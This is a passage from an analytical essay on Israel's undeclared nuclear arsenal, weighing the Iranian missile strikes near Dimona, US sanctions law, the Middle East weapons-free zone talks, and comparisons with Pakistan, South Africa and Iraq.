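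Hours earlier, an air strike had hit Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment site. Iranian state television called the missile attack a "response" to that strike, according to Ada Derana's *Iran hits Israeli town housing nuclear facility in retaliation for Natanz strike* (2026). Iran blamed the United States and Israel for the air strike. The Israeli military said it was "not aware of a strike" at Natanz, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

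Iranian media named the nuclear research centre as the target, but the International Atomic Energy Agency had no indication of damage there, and regional authorities reported no abnormal radiation, according to L'Orient Today's *IAEA says no damage reported at Israel's Dimona nuclear site* (2026). The missiles are known to have hit the town of Dimona and Arad, which Magdy and colleagues place about 20 kilometres west and about 35 kilometres north of the centre, respectively.

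Both distances are very large for a miss. After the attack of April 2024, analysts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, used the places where Iranian missiles had landed at an Israeli air base to estimate that about half would fall within 1.2 kilometres of their target. If Iran was aiming at the research centre in 2026, two missiles malfunctioned badly on the same evening and both landed in towns by chance. It seems more likely that Iran aimed at the towns and its media named the centre to make the attack look comparable to the one on Natanz. Iran may also have fired other missiles at the centre that Israel shot down.

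Iran could use the attack politically without damaging the reactor. Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, wrote that if Israel could not intercept missiles in the "heavily protected Dimona area", the battle was entering a new phase.

Nobody had targeted Israel's main nuclear research centre earlier in this war (CBS News, *2 Iranian strikes on towns near Israel's main nuclear research center*), though Iraq had fired at it in 1991. Dimona's residents had long thought that living near the centre kept them safe (Krämer, 2026, *Dimona residents take stock after Iran missile strike*).

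If Iran aimed at the reactor, the arsenal failed to deter an attack on the site most closely associated with it. If Iran deliberately avoided the reactor, its leaders may have feared nuclear retaliation, but they may also have feared a heavier conventional attack or worried about spreading radioactive material over Palestinians and Jordanians.

### A failure of deterrence, or a limit that held

Iraq and Iran were both convinced that Israel had nuclear weapons, but they still fired hundreds of missiles at it. These attacks were failures of deterrence if the weapons were expected to keep missiles away from Israeli cities. Iran had left most of the fighting to its allies for decades, but Israel's arsenal did not stop it from attacking directly in April 2024 and repeatedly afterwards. Opacity was probably not to blame, because an Israeli declaration would only have confirmed what both governments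 already believed.

The other reading is that the arsenal limited how far both countries went. They used conventional warheads, and neither made a serious attempt to destroy or conquer Israel. Leonid Tsukanov, a consultant to a Russian research institute, argues in PIR Center's *The Roar of the Lone Lion* (2026) that Israel would use nuclear weapons only against a threat to its existence. None of these attacks came close to posing such a threat. Israel could deal with them using shelters, interceptors and its air force, so a threat of nuclear retaliation would have been hard to believe.

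A weakness of this second reading is that almost any attack Israel survives can be made to fit it. Only cases in which an enemy could have gone further and had some reason to do so give it real support. Iraq is such a case because it had chemical warheads and did not use them, although American threats may explain this just as well as Israeli ones.

Iran is a much poorer test of nuclear deterrence than Iraq. It had no nuclear weapon, so its failure to use one is not evidence of deterrence. It belongs to the treaty that bans chemical weapons, and although the United States has accused it of violating that treaty, there is no public evidence that it had chemical warheads ready for its missiles and decided against using them. It also could not have invaded Israel, which is about 1,000 kilometres away with other countries in between. Iran did show restraint in April 2024, when it announced after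 one night that it was finished, but the conventional strength of Israel and the United States is enough to explain that.

Iran was also often responding to an attack, which makes deterrence harder. In Schelling's account, a threat works only if the target believes that holding back will spare it. In June 2025 and from February 2026, Iran's leaders were already under heavy bombardment and had little reason to think so. In the inequality for deterrence, the gain from attacking (*G*) then has to include whatever they expected to lose by doing nothing, such as their authority at home and their ability to discourage further strikes. A small chance of nuclear retaliation would have had to outweigh all of that, so it is not surprising that Israel's arsenal did not stop Iran from responding to the bombing of Tehran.

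The attacks of October 2024 and June 2026 are stronger evidence against the arsenal's deterrent value. Iran was not under bombardment on either day and was responding largely to Israeli attacks on its allies in Lebanon. It could have stayed out with much less harm to itself, but it chose to fire at Israel.

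## What opacity gained and cost in diplomacy

Opacity did not stop Iraq or Iran from firing missiles at Israel, but its defenders credit it mainly with diplomatic gains. They argue that it protected American aid and made it easier for Arab governments not to build nuclear weapons. The aid did continue and Egypt has no bomb, but it is hard to know what would have happened if Israel had declared its arsenal. The best evidence comes from other states that Washington punished for their nuclear programmes, and from neighbours of Israel that did try to get a bomb.

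### American aid and the sanctions laws

In 2016 the United States promised Israel $38 billion in military aid over ten years, or $3.8 billion a year. Critics often say that this aid is illegal because Israel has nuclear weapons outside the NPT. They cite two amendments that Congress passed in the 1970s, named after Senators Stuart Symington and John Glenn. But possessing nuclear weapons does not trigger either amendment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions* (2010), the president must cut off aid if he determines that a country has done one of a few specific things. The main ones are these:

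| Law | What triggers it | How the president can avoid the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Symington amendment (1976) | Supplying or receiving uranium-enrichment technology without international safeguards | Certify that a cut-off would seriously harm vital American interests, and that the country has given assurances it will not acquire nuclear weapons |
| Glenn amendment (1977), reprocessing | Supplying or receiving technology for extracting plutonium | Certify that a cut-off would harm American non-proliferation aims or the common defence |
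| Glenn amendment, explosions | Detonating a nuclear device, if the NPT does not count the country as a nuclear-weapon state | Delay for 30 days while Congress is in session, and after that only with Congress's approval |

Israel escapes most of these rules because the relevant events happened before the rules' cutoff dates. The US Code (2010) applies the reprocessing rule only to transfers on or after 4 August 1977, and French engineers had helped build Dimona's plant in the 1960s. Another rule covers states that illegally export bomb-related equipment from the United States, but only for exports since August 1985. Three months before that date, American prosecutors had charged a California businessman with shipping Israel about 800 krytrons, fast switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. The Symington amendment would matter if Israel had traded in enrichment equipment, but no president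 has determined that it did.

The rule on explosions is more dangerous for Israel because of a flash that an American satellite recorded in September 1979. Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, wrote that an official finding of an Israeli explosion after 1977 would "effectively end all US aid to Israel" unless the government waived the law (quoted in The Nation, 2024). Newell Highsmith, a former State Department official who handled non-proliferation law, agrees.

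Each cut-off requires a determination by the president, and *Is US Aid to Israel Legal Under American Nonproliferation Law?* (2026), an article on Military.com, cites this discretion to explain why no president has applied the laws to Israel. A president who never says officially what he knows about Israel's programme has no finding to act on. This silence protects the aid mainly from questions about a suspected nuclear test in 1979. If Israel announced that it had nuclear weapons, it would not be admitting to a test or a forbidden transfer, so the aid could probably continue under both amendments. A different statute covers the manufacture of nuclear explosives, but it stops only nuclear exports, and Israel receives hardly any.

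President Carter had a motive to doubt that the 1979 flash was an Israeli test. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Double Flash* (2019), several specialists writing in *Foreign Policy* think he refused to acknowledge a test because he feared the sanctions that would follow. Carter had also just cut off aid to Pakistan over its secret enrichment plant, and Fairewinds' *Flash from the past* points out that ignoring an Israeli test so soon afterwards would have been a glaring double standard. These motives don't prove a cover-up, however, and the scientists who doubted that an explosion had occurred gave technical reasons that others could check.

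Geronik (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, hypothesises a further benefit, that ignoring the arsenal lets Washington keep declaring its commitment to Israel's security without signing a formal defence treaty. This hypothesis fits the American reluctance to offer such a treaty in 1969.

### How Washington treated Pakistan and India

Pakistan and India also stayed outside the NPT, so how Washington treated them gives some idea of what Israel avoided. Hathaway (2000) describes this treatment in *Confrontation and Retreat*. Carter found Pakistan in violation of the Symington amendment in 1979. From 1982 to 1990, Pakistan received American aid only because presidents waived the law. For most of that time the Soviet army was fighting in Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance.

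In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler amendment, which applied only to Pakistan and required the president to certify every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. President George H. W. Bush could not do so in October 1990, and most aid stopped. Pakistan had neither tested nor declared a weapon, but its silence did not protect its aid once the law prohibited possession and Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. Congress has never passed such a law about Israel, and that choice has probably mattered more to Israel's aid than what Israeli officials said or kept secret.

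India tested nuclear weapons on 11 May 1998, for the first time in 24 years. President Clinton imposed the Glenn sanctions two days later, and similar ones on Pakistan on 30 May after it tested too. He had to end most aid and all arms sales, and American officials opposed international loans to both countries. Pakistan, which was short of foreign currency, suffered more than India.

Congress started to weaken the sanctions almost at once. In July it exempted credits for buying American farm products. That autumn it let the president waive most non-military sanctions for a year, and in 1999 it gave him indefinite authority to waive them all. President George W. Bush lifted what remained in September 2001, when he wanted Pakistan's help against the Taliban.

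The military sanctions on India and Pakistan lasted about 40 months. At its present rate of aid, Israel would receive nearly $13 billion in that time. A detected test might have lost Israel roughly that much, though the figure is probably too high, because Israel has far more support in Congress than India or Pakistan had, and Congress could have approved a waiver within weeks. Declaring the arsenal without testing would have put the aid at even less risk. The risk was greater around 1980, when the laws were new and Israel's economy depended much more on American money. It is therefore plausible that opacity about the 1979 flash saved the aid, but the argument that opacity about the arsenal itself did so is rather weak.

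### Egypt's decision to join the NPT

Egypt signed a peace treaty with Israel in March 1979 and ratified the NPT in February 1981, giving up the right to build nuclear weapons even though Israel had them. Yair Evron argued that opacity helped Arab governments tolerate this, because an undeclared arsenal put less public pressure on them to match it.

Egypt's conduct fits the argument. Sadat had talked publicly about Israel's weapons before the 1973 war, so he knew about them when he made peace. But he would have found it harder to persuade Egyptians to renounce nuclear weapons if an Israeli prime minister had just announced that Israel had them.

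Sadat also had other reasons to make peace and ratify the NPT, and they are enough to explain both decisions. Peace brought back the Sinai and a great deal of American aid. Ratifying the NPT allowed Egypt to seek nuclear power stations from Western suppliers, who wanted their customers to be members, and the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Egypt four months later. Egypt's archives are closed, so historians cannot check whether Sadat's advisers discussed Israel's silence. Evron's argument may be right, but it relies on a guess about how Egypt would have reacted to a declaration.

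Some Israelis go further and credit the bomb with bringing Israel's enemies to the negotiating table. Shimon Peres said in 1998 that Israel had built its nuclear option to get an Oslo, not a Hiroshima. If they are right, the credit belongs to the arsenal rather than to Israel's silence about it, because the bomb could have had that effect only if the Arabs believed it existed.

Egypt also objected openly to the arsenal. It has refused to sign the treaty banning chemical weapons, citing Israel's absence from the NPT. It also became the most persistent advocate of a Middle East without nuclear weapons.

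### Four secret programmes and two air strikes

If opacity was meant to prevent a nuclear race in the region, the cases of Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran count heavily against it. All four had joined the NPT by 1975. Iraq, Libya and Iran later pursued nuclear weapons in secret, and Syria very likely built a reactor suited to making plutonium for them. Libya bought enrichment equipment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and gave up its programme in December 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003.

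The Iraqi, Iranian and Libyan nuclear programmes are weaker evidence against opacity than they seem, because Israel was only one of the reasons for them. Iraq and Iran fought each other for eight years, and each feared the other's programme. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, wanted prestige and protection against the United States. A declared Israeli bomb might also have led to more programmes, or faster ones, though nobody can test this.

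But none of the four states got a bomb, and Israeli silence was hardly the main cause. Israel used force against three of them. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin announced that Israel would let no enemy acquire weapons of mass destruction. Israel destroyed the reactor in eastern Syria on 6 September 2007 and attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026.

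Israel handled the first two strikes very differently. It openly claimed the 1981 attack. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike in resolution 487 and called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under international inspection. President Reagan held up deliveries of F-16 fighters for about two months. Arab and Iranian diplomats still quote the resolution, so the strike drew attention to the reactor that Israel did not want to discuss.

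Israel did not officially acknowledge its 2007 attack on Syria's reactor until 2018. President George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that Olmert wanted complete secrecy to avoid backing Assad into a corner and forcing him to retaliate. Assad denied that the building had been a reactor, cleared the site and did not strike back, and the Security Council passed no resolution. This is some of the best evidence that official silence can let a rival ignore something he knows. The comparison with Israel's attack on Iraq's reactor is imperfect, since that reactor was open to inspectors, while Syria had broken its obligations by hiding its own and had few allies to complain on its behalf.

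The bombing delayed one Iraqi route to a bomb, but it probably gave Iraq more reason to take another and may have made the programme worse. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had only drifted towards a nuclear weapons option before the attack, and that Saddam started a determined secret programme afterwards. Iraq was perhaps a few years from a weapon when the Gulf War interrupted the programme in 1991.

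### The plan for a weapons-free Middle East

In 1974 Iran, with Egypt's support, proposed a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, and in 1990 Egypt extended the proposal to chemical and biological weapons. The states of the region would ban all these weapons from their territory and let inspectors verify the ban.

The proposal for a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction became important in 1995, when NPT members had to decide whether to extend the treaty beyond its initial 25-year term. Arab members were reluctant to make the treaty permanent while Israel remained outside it. The United States, Britain and Russia therefore sponsored a resolution supporting the zone, and the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. Arab governments have since regarded the resolution as one of the conditions of their consent.

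Fifteen years later they had received nothing for it. At the 2010 review conference, NPT members agreed that the three sponsors and the UN Secretary-General would convene a conference on the zone in 2012. Elbahtimy recalls in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the delegates applauded when they adopted the final document. Israel rejected the document the next day as "deeply flawed".

Finland agreed to host the conference, but the United States announced on 23 November 2012 that it could not take place. American officials blamed turmoil in the region and said they would not support a conference that pressured or isolated any state. Russia thought a delay was justified only if the region's governments consented and set a new date by the following April. Both statements are in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, a collection of diplomatic documents. Egypt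 walked out of an NPT meeting in protest in April 2013.

Israeli and Arab diplomats then met five times in Switzerland between October 2013 and June 2014. Israel wanted the conference to discuss regional security in general and to decide everything by consensus. The Arab states wanted it to focus on the zone and to meet by a deadline. In an April 2015 paper, Israel blamed the Arab side for ending the talks. The Arab group wrote in 2019 that Israel had obstructed all serious preparation. Both papers are advocacy. The talks probably failed because each side thought the other's agenda would decide the outcome in advance.

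At the 2015 review conference, Arab members backed a text under which the Secretary-General would convene the zone conference by March 2016, even without agreement on its agenda. The United States, Britain and Canada refused, and a month of negotiations on the whole treaty ended without a final document. Netanyahu thanked President Obama for the American refusal. This is the clearest documented diplomatic loss to Washington from the arrangement, because it gave up a document it otherwise wanted in order to protect a state outside the treaty.

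The Arab states took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where they did not need consensus. In 2018 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to hold a conference every year until it produced a treaty. The conference met every year from 2019 to 2025 except 2020. Twenty-three states from the region attended the first session, but Israel has never attended. In 2024 the members noted that the United States was the only invited observer that had never come.

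The delegates agree on the main prohibitions and on requiring every member to join the NPT first. They disagree about when the treaty should take effect. Some want every invited state to ratify it first, which would let Israel block it by not ratifying. Without such a rule, the treaty could take effect sooner, but it would bind only states that have no nuclear weapons. The conference cannot resolve this dilemma while Israel is absent.

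Most governments support the Arab position, though fewer do when a resolution singles out Israel. In 2025 a General Assembly resolution in favour of the zone received 173 votes, with 3 against and 3 abstentions. Another, which called on Israel to join the NPT and give up nuclear weapons, received 145, with 6 against and 30 abstentions.

The 2026 review conference also failed, but over Iran. Its president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, announced on 22 May that the members could not agree on even a short final text. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. This was the third review conference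 in a row to fail, after a dispute over Russia's war in Ukraine ended the 2022 conference. The 2026 text would have reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, as the association noted in *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), so the dispute over Iran deprived the zone of another endorsement.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not concentrate on regional issues, though they cannot ignore them. Giving these issues less attention would make agreement easier, but Arab governments could fairly object that they agreed to make the treaty permanent in 1995 because of a promise about their region.

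Opacity is probably less to blame for this failure than critics suggest. The zone requires disarmament, and a declared Israel would also have refused to disarm before it had peace with its neighbours. But opacity also prevents Israel from negotiating anything smaller. It cannot offer to cap its arsenal or stop making plutonium for weapons without admitting that the arsenal and the production exist. Israel and several Arab states held regional arms-control talks in the early 1990s, but these broke down in 1995, largely because Egypt wanted nuclear weapons on the agenda and Israel did not. A declared Israel might have been able to trade a production freeze for something useful, but no government has ever made that offer, so nobody knows what it would have been worth.

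### The charge of a double standard

Iran complained in 2026 that it belonged to the NPT and had accepted inspections, yet two nuclear-armed states had bombed its facilities, and one of them, Israel, had never joined the treaty or admitted that it has nuclear weapons. This was a version of an old complaint. Arab governments that have no sympathy for Iran also object that Washington punishes some states for their nuclear programmes but will not even mention Israel's. The House Democrats who wrote to Rubio in May 2026 made a similar point.

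The usual reply is that Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and so cannot be in breach of it. Iran joined, promised not to build nuclear weapons, and received the benefits of membership. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found that Iran then broke its inspection agreement. Iran has not let inspectors into the sites damaged by the American bombing of June 2025 since the attack, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

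This is a good answer to the charge that Israel breaks the law, but it does not explain why Washington treats states outside the treaty so differently. India and Pakistan never joined either, and the United States cut off their aid. The fact that they tested openly and Israel has not is only a partial defence, because Pakistan lost its aid in 1990, before it had tested. Leonard Weiss's *A double-flash from the past and Israel's nuclear arsenal* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2018) also argues that Israel very likely did test in 1979. The more candid defence is that Israel is a friend and Washington trusts it with the bomb, but American officials cannot say so in public without acknowledging that the bomb exists.

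The complaint that Washington is inconsistent about nuclear weapons is easy to document, but its effects are hard to measure. It has lost the United States votes at the UN and contributed to the failure of the 2015 NPT Review Conference. It also gives Iran a good argument in debates, but there is little evidence that Iran would have enriched less uranium if Washington had been more consistent.

### Costs at home and to allies

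Israelis have very little control over their country's nuclear weapons. The Knesset held its first open debate on them in February 2000, after Issam Makhoul, an Arab member, went to court to get one. It lasted less than an hour, and the minister who replied for the government repeated the usual pledge. Officials brief a small parliamentary committee on the programme in secret. Outsiders cannot judge how hard the committee's members press the officials, and voters cannot hold the members to account for it.

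Vanunu suffered the most of any individual. The court sentenced him in 1988 to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the government barred him from leaving the country or speaking freely to foreigners. Opacity was only partly responsible for this harsh treatment, since the United States and Britain, which acknowledge their weapons, would also have prosecuted a technician who photographed a warhead plant.

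The reactor at Dimona is over sixty years old, and no foreign inspector has a right to enter it, though inspectors visit a smaller, American-supplied reactor at Soreq. The Israeli Atomic Energy Commission both runs Dimona and supervises its safety, so the people responsible for reporting a serious fault work for the organisation that would be accountable for it. An accident would also affect Israel's neighbours, and the Arab group complained in 2019 that they could not learn what safety standards Israel applied. An independent Israeli regulator would help and could work in secret, whereas a declaration would not necessarily help, since other nuclear states also keep inspectors out of their military reactors.

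Opacity creates a different risk for allies, who may fight beside Israel without knowing what would lead it to use a nuclear weapon. American forces fought beside Israel in 2026, and no public document indicates that their commanders knew. Israel may have told a few senior Americans privately, but American officials are not allowed to mention the arsenal even to Congress, so they can hardly plan for its use with anyone outside a very small circle. NATO's members, by contrast, have discussed nuclear planning in a standing committee since the 1960s. Acknowledging the arsenal would make such discussions easier, but Israel might still not reveal its threshold, since declared nuclear powers also keep theirs vague.

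Germany has a related problem because it has built submarines for Israel and paid part of the cost, while denying that it knows of any nuclear role for them. *Der Spiegel* reported in 2012 that former senior officials in the German defence ministry had always assumed there was one. An honest parliamentary debate about the sales would have had to take that role as given, even though the government would not confirm it.

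### Cohen's case for change and the case against it

Avner Cohen thinks opacity was right for the 1960s but has outlived its purpose. His main objection, in *The Worst-Kept Secret* (2010), is that it is incompatible with democracy. Citizens cannot debate what the weapons are for, courts and parliament defer to the officials in charge, and journalists pretend not to know what is common knowledge. He wants Israel to give the nuclear programme a legal basis and proper oversight, in gradual steps agreed with Washington. The first would be the looser censorship he proposed the same year.

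He also thinks that silence hurts Israel abroad. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2010, he and the physicist Marvin Miller argued that a country that will not admit to its weapons cannot show that it has handled them responsibly. They wrote that an open Israel could take credit for its restraint and join in arms control, much as India has won acceptance since its tests. India's example partly supports this, because Washington approved a deal to sell it civilian nuclear technology ten years after punishing it. But India's size and its rivalry with China were also major reasons for the deal.

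Israelis who want to keep the policy, such as the arms-control specialist Emily Landau, answer that it works and that there is never a good time to change it. A declaration could force Arab governments to respond, and Iran could use it to justify leaving the NPT. Most importantly, Israel can declare its weapons whenever it likes but can never take the declaration back. That is a strong reason to wait if waiting does little harm, but Cohen replies, in effect, that the harm to Israelis themselves is not small.

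One side points to harm to oversight that is visible now, while the other predicts a bad reaction abroad. Even an uncertain prediction can deserve a lot of weight when the feared outcome is another nuclear state in the region.

Several of Cohen's aims do not require a declaration. In 2002 the Knesset passed a law defining the powers of Shin Bet, the internal security service, which had operated for half a century without one. The Knesset could pass a similar law for the Atomic Energy Commission and give a separate body authority over the reactor's safety. The law could mention the research centre at Dimona without using the word "weapon". Defenders of opacity would worry that members of the Knesset would ask what else the commission does, but a minister could give the same answer that ministers have given since the 1960s.

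## Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq as comparisons

Israel has kept its arsenal undeclared with help from the United States, and no state in its region has openly tested a bomb. Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq also kept outsiders guessing about their weapons, but in less favourable conditions. Pakistan ended the ambiguity by testing nuclear weapons in 1998. South Africa dismantled its bombs before admitting that it had built them. Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction left when the United States invaded in 2003, and American suspicion that it did was at least part of the reason for the war.

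### Pakistan's undeclared bomb

Pakistan started its weapons programme in 1972, two years before India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. Most scholars count Pakistan as a covert nuclear power from 1990, but Fair argues in *Pakistan's Nuclear Program* that it may have been one since 1979. That seems early for a usable weapon, because Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta was only starting up. More relevant here, she uses American archives to show that India was well aware of the programme throughout the 1970s and 1980s.

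In July 1982 President Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to tell Pakistan's ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" of Pakistan's secret nuclear dealings. Walters reported that Zia either did not know about them or was "the most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met", according to Dawn. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* points out that publicity could have endangered American aid to Pakistan, a partner in the Afghan war. Washington therefore wanted silence about Pakistan's bomb, as it did about Israel's, but in Pakistan's case only for as long as it needed the country's help.

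Pakistan strongly hinted at its nuclear capability twice in 1987. In January, while Indian and Pakistani troops faced each other after a huge Indian exercise, A. Q. Khan told the Indian journalist Kuldip Nayar that Pakistan had the bomb. *The Observer* in London printed the interview on 1 March, and Khan then disowned it. The two armies had already begun to withdraw, so the article could not have ended the crisis, though India may have received a similar message in private. Later in March, Zia told *Time* magazine that Pakistan could build a bomb whenever it wished.

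Zia's wording suited the Pressler amendment, which made aid depend on whether Pakistan possessed a nuclear device, not whether it could build one. In 1968, Paul Warnke had told Yitzhak Rabin that components counted as a weapon even if they were kept in separate rooms. Certifying Pakistan would have been much harder by that standard.

In July 1987, US authorities arrested a Pakistani, Arshed Pervez, for illegal nuclear procurement. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, believed that Pakistan had already crossed an American "red line" on uranium enrichment and wanted to cut off aid, according to a summary in the Digital Archive. That November, Secretary of State George Shultz nevertheless recommended certifying that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear device", as Adelman told the president in *Certification on Pakistan* (1987). Reagan made that certification every year until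 he left office. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) concludes that his White House put the Afghan war ahead of enforcing its non-proliferation laws. The administration had also argued publicly that Pakistan would not need the bomb if it had enough conventional arms (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

Certification and most American aid ended in October 1990, and nearly five years later Pakistan still had not received 28 F-16s it had ordered, as Pressler (1995) told the Senate. In 1992 its foreign secretary, Shahryar Khan, told *The Washington Post* that Pakistan had the components of a bomb, which went further than any Israeli official has gone on purpose. But Pakistan did not test or formally declare a weapon for almost eight years after it lost American protection, so a state can evidently stay silent without a patron.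 It may have been hoping to get the aid back, and Congress did relax the ban a little in 1995.

### Why Pakistan tested in 1998

India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. Pakistan's generals had known about India's basic capability since 1974 and learned little about it from the new tests. But the tests put Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif in a difficult public position. India's home minister, L. K. Advani, warned Pakistan to take account of the new situation in Kashmir, the territory both countries claim. The opposition leader, Benazir Bhutto, demanded a test and threw her bangles into a crowd to suggest that Sharif was unmanly. President Clinton telephoned Sharif several times to offer aid in return for restraint, but Sharif refused.

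Pakistan's decision to test after India did is some of the best evidence that public acknowledgement puts more pressure on a rival than private knowledge does. Sharif could have tolerated an Indian bomb that he merely knew about, as his predecessors had, but he could hardly appear to do nothing after India had tested several. The evidence is not conclusive, because Pakistan had prepared a test tunnel years before, and some of its scientists and officers probably wanted to use it anyway and may have treated India's tests as an excuse.

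It is harder to say what Pakistan gained by declaring. If Fair is right about how much India knew, the tests can have strengthened India's belief that Pakistan had a bomb only slightly, though they did show that Pakistan's designs worked. In 1999 Pakistani soldiers crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil in Kashmir, and India drove them back without sending its own forces across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. Some writers credit Pakistan's bomb for India's restraint, but the two countries had also avoided war in the crises of 1987 and 1990, when the bomb was undeclared, and India had diplomatic reasons to look like the injured party in 1999. The tests brought the sanctions of 1998, although Pakistan had less American aid left to lose than in the 1980s.

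Pakistan's undeclared period also weakens the argument that opacity rules out arms control. In December 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of these installations every January. Neither had to admit to having nuclear weapons to sign the agreement. Israel could in principle sign a similar agreement, but only with a neighbour willing to recognise it.

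### South Africa's three-phase plan

South Africa came under suspicion before it had a bomb. On 30 July 1977 a Soviet satellite found a test site in the Kalahari desert, and Moscow told Washington. Under international pressure, South Africa sealed the shafts with concrete and abandoned the site. Pabian (1995) writes that the discovery removed most doubts about the country's intentions and capabilities. Outsiders were right about the intentions but premature about the capability, because the enrichment plant produced its first small quantity of highly enriched uranium only in January 1978, according to *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a chronology by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

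In 1978 P. W. Botha, then defence minister, approved a plan for using the weapons politically:

1. In peacetime, the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons.
2. If a serious attack threatened the country, it would secretly reveal them to Western governments, above all the United States.
3. If those governments still did not help, it would announce the weapons or explode one underground.

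South Africa's white government was fighting guerrillas and, in Angola, Cuban troops armed by the Soviet Union. Nuclear weapons were of little use against either. Officials told the Institute for Science and International Security that using one would have been close to suicide. They said the "strategy of uncertainty", as one of them called it, was meant to bring Western governments to South Africa's aid if Soviet-backed forces threatened to overwhelm it. The planners expected Washington to be so opposed to a nuclear test that it would offer help to prevent one.

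The political scientist Vipin Narang calls this a catalytic posture because it is meant to make a third party intervene. He thinks Israel and Pakistan also relied on it for part of their histories. Accounts of the 1973 airlift only modestly support that view of Israel. Most scholars accept it for South Africa, where officials have described the plan themselves.

Ordinary deterrence tries to raise what an attacker expects to lose, whereas South Africa's catalytic posture tried to raise what the United States expected to lose by staying out. The danger is that a frightened patron may punish the weapons' owner instead of helping. That is roughly what had happened in 1977, when the United States and France joined the Soviet Union in pressing South Africa to cancel its test. The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo that November, though in large part because of the government's violent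 treatment of its black population. Botha's planners seem to have assumed that Washington would react differently if South Africa were losing a war. South Africa never reached that point, so the plan remained at its first phase and nobody knows whether the second would have worked.

South Africa built six complete nuclear weapons of a simple type, similar to the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. They were too large for its missiles and would have needed bombers to carry them, according to The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons*. South Africa stored the weapons' components separately, and officials could assemble them only with four approvals, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*. The president held one of the codes. With a few slow bombers and disassembled bombs, South Africa was poorly equipped for a surprise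 attack, but it had enough for a demonstration.

South Africa dismantled its weapons in 1990 and 1991 and joined the NPT in July 1991, but President F. W. de Klerk did not tell parliament about them until 24 March 1993. *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman, 2001) draws on dozens of interviews to weigh possible reasons such as security, rivalries between organisations and international pressure. The Cubans had agreed to leave Angola, the Cold War was ending, and de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation. Many South Africans also suspect that he did not want to leave the bomb to a black government.

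Opacity made disarmament easier for de Klerk, because he did not have to persuade a public that had grown proud of the bomb. He still had to convince foreigners that South Africa had no bombs left. South Africa gave international inspectors the operating records of its enrichment plant and let them visit any site, and they concluded that its account was consistent. Iraq, which had disarmed at about the same time, had given inspectors almost no such records or access.

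### Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council made Iraq's right to export oil depend on giving up its weapons of mass destruction. According to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, the government secretly destroyed its stocks in the summer of 1991 without letting inspectors watch. Iraq thereby lost the easiest way to prove that the weapons were gone. Saddam later told the FBI that excluding the inspectors had been a mistake, as *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle, 2009) reports.

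Charles Duelfer's Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that looked for the weapons after the invasion, found that Iraq had had no militarily significant stocks since about the mid-1990s. The CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), a chapter of Duelfer's report, describes a "difficult balancing act". Saddam needed inspectors to say that he had disarmed so that the UN would lift sanctions, but he also wanted Iran to think that he might still have chemical weapons, which he believed had saved Iraq in the war of the 1980s. He thought the UN's failure to reach a firm conclusion made Iran hesitate.

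Saddam said much the same to the FBI agent George Piro in 2004. According to the Mail & Guardian, he was more worried about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about the US reaction to keeping inspectors out, and thought the inspectors would have shown Iran "where to inflict maximum damage".

The plan could have worked in theory. With the invented figures used earlier, even a 2 per cent suspicion could deter an attack on a state's survival, while a preventive attack on a defenceless owner made sense only if suspicion passed 50 per cent. Between those levels, Saddam could have been safe from both Iran and the United States. But he could not control how strongly he was suspected, or give Tehran and Washington different impressions.

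There is also no good evidence that doubt about Iraq's weapons deterred Iran. The Duelfer Report records that in April 2001 Iran fired more than 60 missiles at an Iranian opposition group's camp in Iraq, so the doubt did not prevent limited attacks. Nobody has shown that Iran was considering a larger attack.

### How deliberate was the doubt?

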